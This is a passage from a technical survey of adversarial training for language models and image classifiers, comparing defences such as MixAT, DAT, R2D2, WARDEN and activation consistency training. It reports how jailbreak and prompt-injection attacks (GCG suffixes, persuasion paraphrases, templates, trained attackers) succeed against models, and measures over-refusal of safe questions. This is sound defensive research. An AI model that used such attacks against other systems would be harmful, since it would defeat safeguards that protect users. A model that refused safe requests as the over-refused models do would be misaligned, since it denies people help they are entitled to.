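where R(x) is a set of paraphrases. They come from PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using a fixed list of persuasion strategies and takes little computation. For each batch, MixAT attacks the paraphrases with probability α and the original requests otherwise. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed originals but never combines the two changes.

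The next table gives results for the chat model Zephyr-7B, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of the tested attacks worked. The last two columns show the share of harmless questions the model answered. XSTest questions are safe but sound dangerous, and the plain questions are simple requests.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Plain questions | XSTest |
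|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| PAP paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| LAT | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 85.0 | 47.2 |
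| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 56.4 |

Training on one kind of text attack protected mainly against that kind. R2D2 stopped GCG completely but not PAP, while training on paraphrases stopped PAP but not GCG. CAT stopped most suffix attacks and human-written jailbreaks but failed against about 40% of rewritten requests. MixAT protected against both kinds of attack and refused fewer safe questions than CAT.

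Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training made it about eight times as expensive. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked fell from 15% to 7.5%, but the model refused more of the safe questions. MixAT's advantage in helpfulness depended on the model. Llama3-8B trained with MixAT answered only 40% of the XSTest questions, compared with 48% when trained with CAT and 98% before adversarial training.

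LAT's poor result in the table comes from a version that the MixAT researchers trained themselves, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how LAT compares with CAT. On Llama3-8B, they could test a released LAT model. For 40% of requests, at least one attack worked against that model, compared with 82.5% for their own CAT model.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each success rate comes from only 40 requests and a single request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. GCG succeeded against the released CAT model 5% of the time here, but 15% in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), which introduces WARDEN, a way to reweight adversarial examples.

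### Prompts that continuous training misses

A perturbation around a training request can only reach nearby embeddings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that models remain vulnerable to natural prompts outside this region, such as a request put into the past tense or translated into another language. They call these prompts data-specific because the same prompt tends to work on many models, while a GCG suffix tends to work only on the model it was made for.

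To find such prompts, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They fix the harmful reply and let the diffusion model fill in a prompt that could have led to it. This is called inpainting. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then runs a continuous attack on each generated prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{safe}})\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

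The last term keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those it gave before training. For each type of harmful request, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best. In practice, they drop the perturbation budget, so only the number of attack steps limits how far the embeddings can move.

The test used 100 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random changes to a request, such as scrambled words and capital letters. The direct attack repeats the unaltered request 1,000 times. The table shows success rates in percent, with XSTest scores in the last column.

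| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
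| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

Continuous training with CAT, LAT and MixAT stopped nearly all the suffix attacks and random changes, but inpainted prompts still worked on at least 75% of requests. When models were trained on inpainted prompts without a continuous attack, random changes succeeded 88% of the time. DAT had to combine inpainted prompts with a continuous attack during training to resist both inpainted prompts and random changes.

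DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from inpainting, the attack that also produced its training prompts. On Llama3-8B, MixAT did slightly better than DAT against GCG and PAIR. The comparison leaves out past-tense and translated requests, the examples that motivated DAT. The results therefore show an improvement on natural prompts from one source, and tests with prompts from other sources would show how general it is.

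Hu and colleagues also prove that the training risk approaches the true risk as the generated prompts become more like real ones. Nobody has measured how similar the generated prompts are to real ones, so we can't use the theorem to estimate the remaining gap between the two risks.

Estimates of PAIR's success rate vary widely between papers. PAIR succeeded against CAT on Llama3-8B 13% of the time in this experiment but 70% of the time in MixAT's experiment, where it succeeded against the undefended model 67.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues changed CAT's loss and used a different judge and a different set of requests, any of which could have contributed to the difference. CAT's protection against rewritten requests is much less certain than its protection against suffixes.

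### Simulating jailbroken activations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, generate attacks without using any jailbreak prompts or harmful replies. They start with the activations of a request that the model refuses, h_r, and add a vector:

$$h_{\text{adv}} = h_r + Rv$$

Here v is a direction of length 1 and R is the size of the step. The method searches for many different directions that each cause a large, consistent change in a later layer. For a given harmful request, an average of 62 out of 128 such directions made Llama-3-8B comply when added to the model.

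The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small network f gives each activation a score that is high for refusals, and at test time the method moves activations uphill:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \eta\,\nabla f(h_k)$$

Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack looks for directions that lead to compliance and at which the slope of f is small, so the defence can barely move the activation. The defence then makes the slope steeper at those points and nearly flat around harmless requests, which should pass through unchanged.

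Chen and colleagues tested six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives the average harmfulness score of the replies and the share of borderline but safe questions that the model refused, both in percent.

| Model | Harm, undefended | Harm, LAT | Harm, simulated | Refused, undefended | Refused, LAT | Refused, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 38.4 | 16.6 |
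| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 32.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 23.3 |

The method was slightly safer than LAT on all three models and refused fewer safe questions. It may have been more helpful partly because its training data included 500 questions from the same benchmark as the borderline test. Scores on science and mathematics questions fell by at most 4 points.

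Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that only pushed the model to begin its reply with a fixed phrase. The simulated activations then resembled fewer kinds of real jailbreak, and the defence was weaker. CAT may have a similar weakness, because it aims each attack at one prewritten harmful reply. Chen and colleagues didn't test inpainted prompts. When GCG targeted the defended Mistral model directly, the harmfulness score rose from 7.1% to as much as 15.5%.

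## Selecting and replenishing adversaries for language models

Continuous attacks take so little computation that a developer can run new ones at every update. Attacks made of real text usually take far more, so developers keep them in a pool and use each one several times. But an attack found against an earlier version of the model may stop working as the weights change, and the model then learns little from it. Developers who keep a pool have to decide how large to make it, how often to refresh it and which attacks to train on.

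### R2D2's pool

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, the method that trains a model on a pool of GCG suffixes. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. R2D2 therefore borrows an idea from "free" training of image classifiers and continues old attacks instead of starting new ones:

1. Fill a pool with 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and the harmful reply it should produce.
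2. At each update, draw eight test cases at random and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. Update the weights on these eight cases and on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, which keeps the attacks varied.

The run lasts 500 updates and takes 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. It uses 4,000 attacks, counting repeats. Running GCG from scratch for each one would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

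Saving this computation makes the attacks weaker. Each test case is selected about once every 22 model updates, so some of its five GCG steps go toward restoring the effectiveness it lost since its last turn. A test case that stays in the pool for 250 updates is selected about 11 times and gets about 55 GCG steps in total, while a full attack often takes 500.

For a prompt x with harmful target t, R2D2 minimises

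$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term is 2.30 when the harmful reply has a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The term can't fall below zero, so it doesn't need CAT's cut-off.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version. R2D2 also improved robustness to every other attack tested, but helped less against attacks, such as PAIR, that don't resemble GCG. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several different attacks.

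### Sampling by loss and recency

R2D2 samples uniformly from its pool, whereas Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, favoured attacks that were recent and still effective. They trained language models as classifiers, for example to detect spam. In each round of training, they generated 200 new adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool that they never emptied, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from 20,000 clean examples.

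Adversarial examples make up 20% of the training set in the first round, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. From the fourth round on, they make up 80%. Once the pool holds more than the 800 examples needed, the method ranks them by loss and by recency, averages the two ranks into r, and samples each example with a weight of

$$\exp(0.005\,r)$$

By round ten the pool holds 2,000 examples. An example that is both the newest and the hardest has an average rank of 2,000. One that is the newest but easiest, or the hardest but oldest, has an average rank of about 1,000 and gets about 1/150 of the top weight, so an attack has to be both new and effective to be sampled often. Because the rule uses ranks, a single example with an enormous loss can't dominate the training set.

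The rule had almost no effect on the largest models because they trained for only five rounds, and in the fifth it selected 800 of the 1,000 examples in the pool. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds, and their pool grew to 12,000 examples. Howe and colleagues compared model sizes and attacks but not sampling rules, so their results don't show whether this rule works better than random sampling.

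They also strengthened the attack during training, raising the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64. At a fixed strength, the attack hardly ever succeeded in later rounds and would have added little to the pool. Curricula for image classifiers similarly increase the number of PGD steps.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

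### Which attacks to put in the pool

Howe and colleagues found that robustness depended on where the attacker put the adversarial text. They trained models on adversarial suffixes, then tested them with the text inserted nine-tenths of the way through the prompt. Large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted attacks at the start of the prompt. A training pool of only suffixes can therefore leave a model vulnerable to the same attack elsewhere in the prompt.

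Training on weak attacks is a poor substitute for training on strong ones. Training on suffixes of random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models benefited less. Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time.

Some attacks take far less computation than GCG. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average computation per request that three attacks needed to break a model on half of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The template attack disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates, such as role-play or an encoded message. The table gives the results in trillions of operations.

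| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, GCG needed 10 times as much computation as PAIR and 17 times as much as the templates. With the computation needed for one GCG attack, a developer could instead fill a pool with many rewritten requests. GCG training also protects less against rewritten requests than against any other attack.

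Old attacks can also start working again. Tulu3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the templates broke it on 50% of requests after supervised training, 67% after preference training and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. None of these stages was adversarial training, but the result is a reason to keep attacks that have stopped working and rerun them after any further training.

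### Human adversaries

People can find failures that an automated search misses, but they are slow. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to attack a classifier that filters a story generator. The generator continues a three-sentence excerpt with one more sentence, and the classifier should reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They trained it against three kinds of attack in turn:

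1. Contractors wrote excerpts and continuations that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already caught, and kept 12,514 for training.
3. Contractors rewrote examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's score. This gave 4,904 more.

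The tool works much like GCG, except that a person chooses among the candidates and checks that the text still describes an injury. Partway through the rounds that used contractors, Ziegler and colleagues also replaced the target with a classifier trained on the examples collected by then. In the first round, they did this to make the attacks more diverse.

The measure of robustness was the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure. Adversarial training roughly doubled this time, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Contractors could still find failures, but these tended to be milder, with injuries that the text implied instead of describing.

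An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement, because on text from the story generator the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training.

### WARDEN

A developer can also keep every attack and change how much weight each one gets. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, gives more weight to adversarial examples with a high loss. It works with CAT, CAPO or MixAT and leaves their attacks unchanged.

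Those methods minimise the average adversarial loss. WARDEN instead minimises the worst average that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the new weights stay within a distance ε of equal weights, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a batch of B examples with losses Lᵢ, this is equivalent to minimising

$$\lambda\varepsilon + \tau\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \lambda+\kappa$$

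over both the model's weights and λ ≥ 0. The constant κ keeps the temperature τ above zero. The gradient of this expression counts each example in proportion to its exponentiated loss:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.5, 1 and 3. At a temperature of 1, their weights are about 7%, 11% and 82%, so the hardest example dominates the update. At a temperature of 10, the weights are about 30%, 32% and 38%, which is nearly equal, as in an ordinary average.

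Zhang and colleagues tried fixing λ, learning it along with the model, and solving for the best value at every update. Solving for λ means finding the temperature at which the weights are exactly ε away from equal, unless they stay closer than that even at the lowest temperature. With ε = 0.1, the temperature for the three losses above is about 2.5, and the weights are 20%, 25% and 55%.

On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time when the temperature λ was solved for, 36.9% when it was learned from a starting value of 5, and 53.6% when it was fixed at 5. A fixed temperature probably does badly because losses shrink during training. At a temperature of 5, losses of 49 and 25 get weights of 99% and 1%, while losses of 0.49 and 0.25 get almost equal weights. Solving for λ adjusts the temperature to the size of the losses.

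The table shows how WARDEN changed the average success rate of four attacks (direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG) and the share of simple harmless questions that the model answered. All figures are percentages. Zhang and colleagues retrained the baselines themselves.

| Model and base method | λ | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, WARDEN |
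|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.12 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.62 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | Solved | 0.00 | 0.13 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | Solved | 10.00 | 5.75 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved | 6.25 | 4.50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 65.0 |

WARDEN's clearest gain was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where attack success fell from 44.12% to 20.63% and the model still answered nearly all the harmless questions. On Llama-3-8B, the learned version stopped every attack in the test but answered only 65% of the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues call this the main exception to WARDEN's good results, but helpfulness fell more on Zephyr-7B with CAPO.

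Most of the other gains are too small to trust, because the robustness test used only 40 requests, as MixAT's did. Retraining the same method can also change the results a lot. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time against the released CAT version of Llama-3-8B and 22.5% of the time against the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained. They also tuned ε and κ separately for each model and method, with ε ranging from 0.05 to 0.8, but left the baselines at their original settings.

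Too much emphasis on hard examples weakened the defense. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was lowest at an ε of about 0.1 and rose at larger values. Similarly, in image classification, GAIRAT's emphasis on easily attacked images produced a lead that disappeared under a better test. WARDEN's test included GCG and AutoDAN, which its training did not, but it included no attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests. WARDEN can only reweight the attacks that the base method finds.

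### Utility data and over-refusal

Researchers have used very different proportions of utility data, the ordinary examples that keep a model from refusing everything. The last two rows of the table are for activation consistency training, a method from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026).

| Training set | Adversarial | Ordinary | Ordinary share |
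|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, first round | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Howe and colleagues, fourth round onwards | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, final classifier | 18,910 | 147,300 | 89% |
| Shah and colleagues, hidden instructions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Shah and colleagues, jailbreaks | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a best share. A spam classifier can't refuse to answer, so Howe and colleagues could use few clean examples with little risk. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this barely affected the quality of the stories because the generator could produce another. When a chat model refuses a question, the user doesn't automatically get another answer.

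Shah and colleagues also multiply the loss on ordinary prompts by a separate factor, so a developer can protect helpfulness more strongly without collecting more data.

The results with WARDEN suggest that CAPO may sometimes need utility data after all. With the solved λ, the CAPO version of Zephyr-7B answered fewer than half of the harmless questions, though the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B versions answered at least 95%. Adding utility data to the Zephyr run would show whether the lack of it caused the problem.

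Over-refusal can increase sharply with little change in a model's scores on tests of knowledge. When the share of harmless questions that Zephyr-7B answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 100% to 65%, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6 points.

R2D2 had a similar problem. *HarmBench* reports that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, and concludes that adversarial training can preserve general performance. But R2D2 refused most of the simple harmless questions in MixAT's later test.

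Testing only with simple questions can miss excessive refusals. The CAT and MixAT models answered nearly all the simple questions but refused many safe ones that sound dangerous. A model whose utility data contains only everyday requests may not learn to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones that sound dangerous, so it makes sense to include some borderline questions in training and keep others for the test.

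### Activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues train on a fixed set of attacks and never refresh it. For jailbreaks, each training pair contains a plain harmful request and a rewritten version that the undefended model obeys. They train the model so that its activations on the rewritten request match those that the original model had on the plain one:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{attack}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

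Here h[ℓ, t] is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and θ₀ is the original model. T contains only the final tokens that both prompts share, typically about six formatting tokens just before the reply. If the original model refuses the plain request, matching its activations should make the new model refuse the rewritten one. The method therefore can't teach a refusal that the original model wouldn't have given.

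They compare this with output consistency training, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to reproduce the original model's whole reply to the plain request, including its written reasoning.

They tested both methods on five reasoning models, first with fixed jailbreaks and then with a trained attacker. The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to break one target. They trained a new attacker from scratch for every combination of model and defence. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

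| Model | Fixed: undefended | Fixed: activations | Fixed: outputs | Trained: undefended | Trained: activations | Trained: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

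The undefended GPT-OSS-20B looks fairly safe under the fixed attacks, which succeeded at a rate of 12.2%, but the trained attacker broke it on 94% of requests.

Part of this gap may come from the number of attempts. The trained attacker had 40 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the fixed test seems to have made one attempt per request. If every attempt had an independent 12.2% chance of working, at least one of 40 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. A fairer comparison would still give both attacks the same number of tries.

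Shah and colleagues' experiments on prompt injection are stronger evidence against fixed tests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, such as a document. After Gemma-4-E4B underwent activation consistency training, fixed injections from one benchmark worked on it only 2.0% of the time. A trained attacker, given eight tries per example on the same kind of task, succeeded on at least 96% of examples. With a 2% chance of success per try, at least one of eight independent tries would succeed only about 15% of the time, so the attacker must have found much better injections.

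Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on outputs protected better than training on activations against the fixed injections in all three benchmarks. In one benchmark, these injections succeeded on 4.4% of examples with output training and 29.6% with activation training. Under the trained attacker, the order reversed, with injections succeeding on 57.4% of examples with output training and 37.0% with activation training. On Qwen3-8B, that benchmark's fixed injections succeeded at nearly equal rates against the two methods, 0.4% and 0.7%, but the rates differed by 35 percentage points under the trained attacker.

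The jailbreak results suggest that a small, fixed set of attacks can sometimes be enough. Activation training used about 100 pairs per model and held up well against attackers that didn't exist when the pairs were made. Output training used the same pairs and was less robust on four of the five models, so what the model learns from each attack may matter as much as how recent the attack is. Activation training also reduced general ability somewhat, lowering MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points.

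The attack success rates near zero may still overstate how safe these models are. An attacker that learns from its successes may stay weak if it almost never succeeds. On GPT-OSS-20B with activation training, the trained attacker succeeded on 1% of requests and the fixed jailbreaks on 4.5%. The difference is within the margin of error, but a trained attacker with 40 tries should do better than one fixed prompt. Training the attacker first on the undefended model and then on the defended one would be a stricter test.

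## Tuning the choices together on a fixed compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing time can use it to attack more images, run longer attacks, train for more epochs or train a larger network. Most experiments vary only one of these, so comparing them requires a common unit of compute.

### A simple cost model

Take one forward and one backward pass on one image as the unit. If training attacks a share ρ of each batch with K gradient steps, and choosing the images costs s per image, the average cost of an image is

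$$C = 1 + \rho K + s$$

Attacking every image with PGD-10 costs 11. Attacking a random 25% costs 3.5, which should make training 3.1 times faster.

A selection rule saves computation only if s is less than (1 − ρ)K. With ten attack steps (K = 10) and a 25% share (ρ = 0.25), scoring can take up to 7.5 units per image before it cancels the saving. With a one-step attack, the limit is 0.75 units. A forward pass takes about a third of a unit, so a rule that needs two would use up nearly all of that saving. Selection therefore makes sense mainly for multi-step attacks.

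### Measured running times

Actual savings can be much smaller than the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues needed 255.62 minutes to train with every image attacked and 198.53 minutes with 25% attacked. This is 1.29 times faster, though they call it nearly a twofold reduction. Even with their added clean loss, which raises the predicted compute from 3.5 to 3.75, the model predicts about 87 minutes for selective training.

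Work that doesn't depend on the attack, such as loading data, could explain the gap only if it took about 170 minutes in both runs. Ordinary training would then take about 70% as long as full adversarial training, but in the experiments of Asante and colleagues it took only 17% to 28% as long. The table gives their training times in minutes, all for the same type of network and GPU.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
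|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 3.25 | 8.07 | 64.68 |
| Every image attacked | 18.73 | 36.63 | 230.21 |
| Local stability (AGAT), 20% | 16.13 | 15.95 | 114.03 |
| Local stability (AGAT), 30% | 16.33 | 16.56 | 121.51 |
| Loss, 20% | 24.18 | 23.97 | 247.51 |
| Margin, 20% | 99.94 | 100.09 | 403.07 |

On CIFAR-10, AGAT reduced training time by only 14%, and the margin rule took more than five times as long as attacking every image. The most likely cause is a slow implementation, since the margin rule needs only one forward pass and Ye and colleagues' own version was faster than full adversarial training. The loss rule is slow because it attacks every image first.

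AGAT's training time on CIFAR-10 barely depended on how many images it attacked. The gap between ordinary and full adversarial training suggests that raising the share of images attacked from 20% to 30% should have added about 1.5 minutes, but it added 0.2. One possible reason is that attack steps have to run one after another, and each step may take almost as long for a small group of images as for a full batch because part of the GPU sits idle. This would also help explain Ye and colleagues' small saving. On Tiny-ImageNet, where larger images keep the GPU busier, AGAT halved the training time.

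Two of the training times in the CIFAR-100 column are anomalous. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images at the same size, and only the network's last layer has to differ, so training should take about as long on both. It did for AGAT, the loss rule and the margin rule, but full adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100, and ordinary training took 2.5 times as long. The loss rule even finished sooner than full adversarial training on CIFAR-100, although it runs the same attacks and then does extra work.

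The full and ordinary runs on CIFAR-100 may have used more epochs or a slower machine. Asante and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they report a 56.5% time saving for AGAT on this dataset. If full adversarial training had taken 18.73 minutes, as on CIFAR-10, the saving would have been about 15%. They also didn't time random selection, which would have separated the time spent on scoring from the time spent on attacks.

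### Fewer attack steps or fewer epochs

A fair test of selection should compare it with simpler ways to save computation. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 models in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, most under one protocol. Their standard model is a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs. They tested with AutoAttack's two PGD variants and a third attack that aims at specific wrong classes.

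One experiment varied the number of attack steps, K, and another varied the number of epochs. The next table combines their results, with accuracy in percent. Compute is the number of epochs times the compute per image, 1 + K.

| Epochs | Attack steps | Cost per image | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 4,400 | 83.11 | 50.16 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,400 | 85.90 | 51.31 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,200 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
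| 200 | 8 | 1,800 | 86.32 | 50.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 84.30 | 49.89 |
| 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 87.98 | 47.91 |
| 200 | 2 | 600 | 87.84 | 47.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 550 | 78.83 | 47.25 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 70.31 | 33.48 |

Halving the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points, while cutting the attack from ten steps to four, which reduced compute by a similar amount, lowered it by 2.9 points. With about half the standard compute, it is therefore better to train for fewer epochs than to use fewer attack steps, at least if robustness matters most. With about a quarter of the standard compute, using a two-step attack is better than training for 50 epochs, because the resulting model is equally robust and its clean accuracy is 9 points higher.

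A selection rule is worth using only if it does better than attacking every image with two steps. Two-step attacks on every image take 3 units of compute per image, less than attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps. In these results, training this way kept 94% of the standard model's robust accuracy. It also needs no scoring and keeps the GPU fully used.

### Which settings matter most

The table compares the attack with more ordinary settings, using Gowal and colleagues' other experiments. It gives the gain in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from changing one setting at a time.

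| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Adding 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 | 7.6 |
| Weight decay, from none to 0.0005 | 5.1 |
| Learning rate, from a smooth cosine decline to two sudden drops | 3.3 |
| Attack steps, from 2 to 10 | 3.1 |
| Larger network, WideResNet-46-20 | 2.4 |
| Averaging the weights over training | 1.5 |
| TRADES loss instead of the ordinary one | 1.1 |
| Training budget, from 8/255 to 9.6/255 | 1.0 |
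| Batch size, from 128 to 512 | 0.9 |
| Smoother activation function (SiLU) | 0.6 |
| Attack steps, from 10 to 16 | 0.5 |

The differences of a point or less are only approximate. The standard model's score is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. For each other setting, Gowal and colleagues trained two models and kept the one that did better on held-out images, which slightly favours those settings.

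The extra images had the largest effect, although that run also processed twice as many images in total. Doubling the epochs without new images lowered robustness, so the gain must come mainly from the new images. Strengthening a very weak attack helps a lot, but beyond about eight steps, adjusting any of several ordinary settings helps more.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages the network from fitting noise. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that it mattered more than nearly every other setting. They compared the settings in more than 20 papers and found three values of weight decay in common use. The table shows how the choice affected robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The first two columns are their results under AutoAttack, and the last two are from Gowal and colleagues.

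| Weight decay | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | WideResNet-28-10 | Same, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.43 | 47.58 | 50.72 | 57.40 |
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 49.03 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.26 | 50.80 | 58.41 |

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, going from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points on the smaller network but changed clean accuracy by only 0.2, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the effect. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the same change raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points.

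The disagreement is too large to be due to chance. The timing of the drops in learning rate doesn't seem to explain it either. Timing could matter because Pang and colleagues observed that models with low weight decay overfit sooner, but both groups made the first drop at epoch 100, and when Pang and colleagues moved it earlier, 0.0005 still did better. The groups used different networks and code, and I don't know which difference is responsible. Both results favour 0.0005 or are at least consistent with it, so it is a sensible starting point, but weight decay may not always matter as much as Pang and colleagues found.

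### Comparisons that ordinary settings distort

Differences in ordinary settings, such as weight decay, can distort comparisons between training methods. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for ordinary PGD training. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on the smaller network with 0.0005, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.5% to 53.8%, which is 1.9 points above PGD training with the same settings. Gowal and colleagues found a lead of 1.1 points. TRADES therefore has a small advantage beyond early stopping.

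Pang and colleagues also tested two choices about attack strength. Stopping attacks early, as in friendly adversarial training, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.5% to about 86%. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Raising the perturbation budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, more than either change to the attack.

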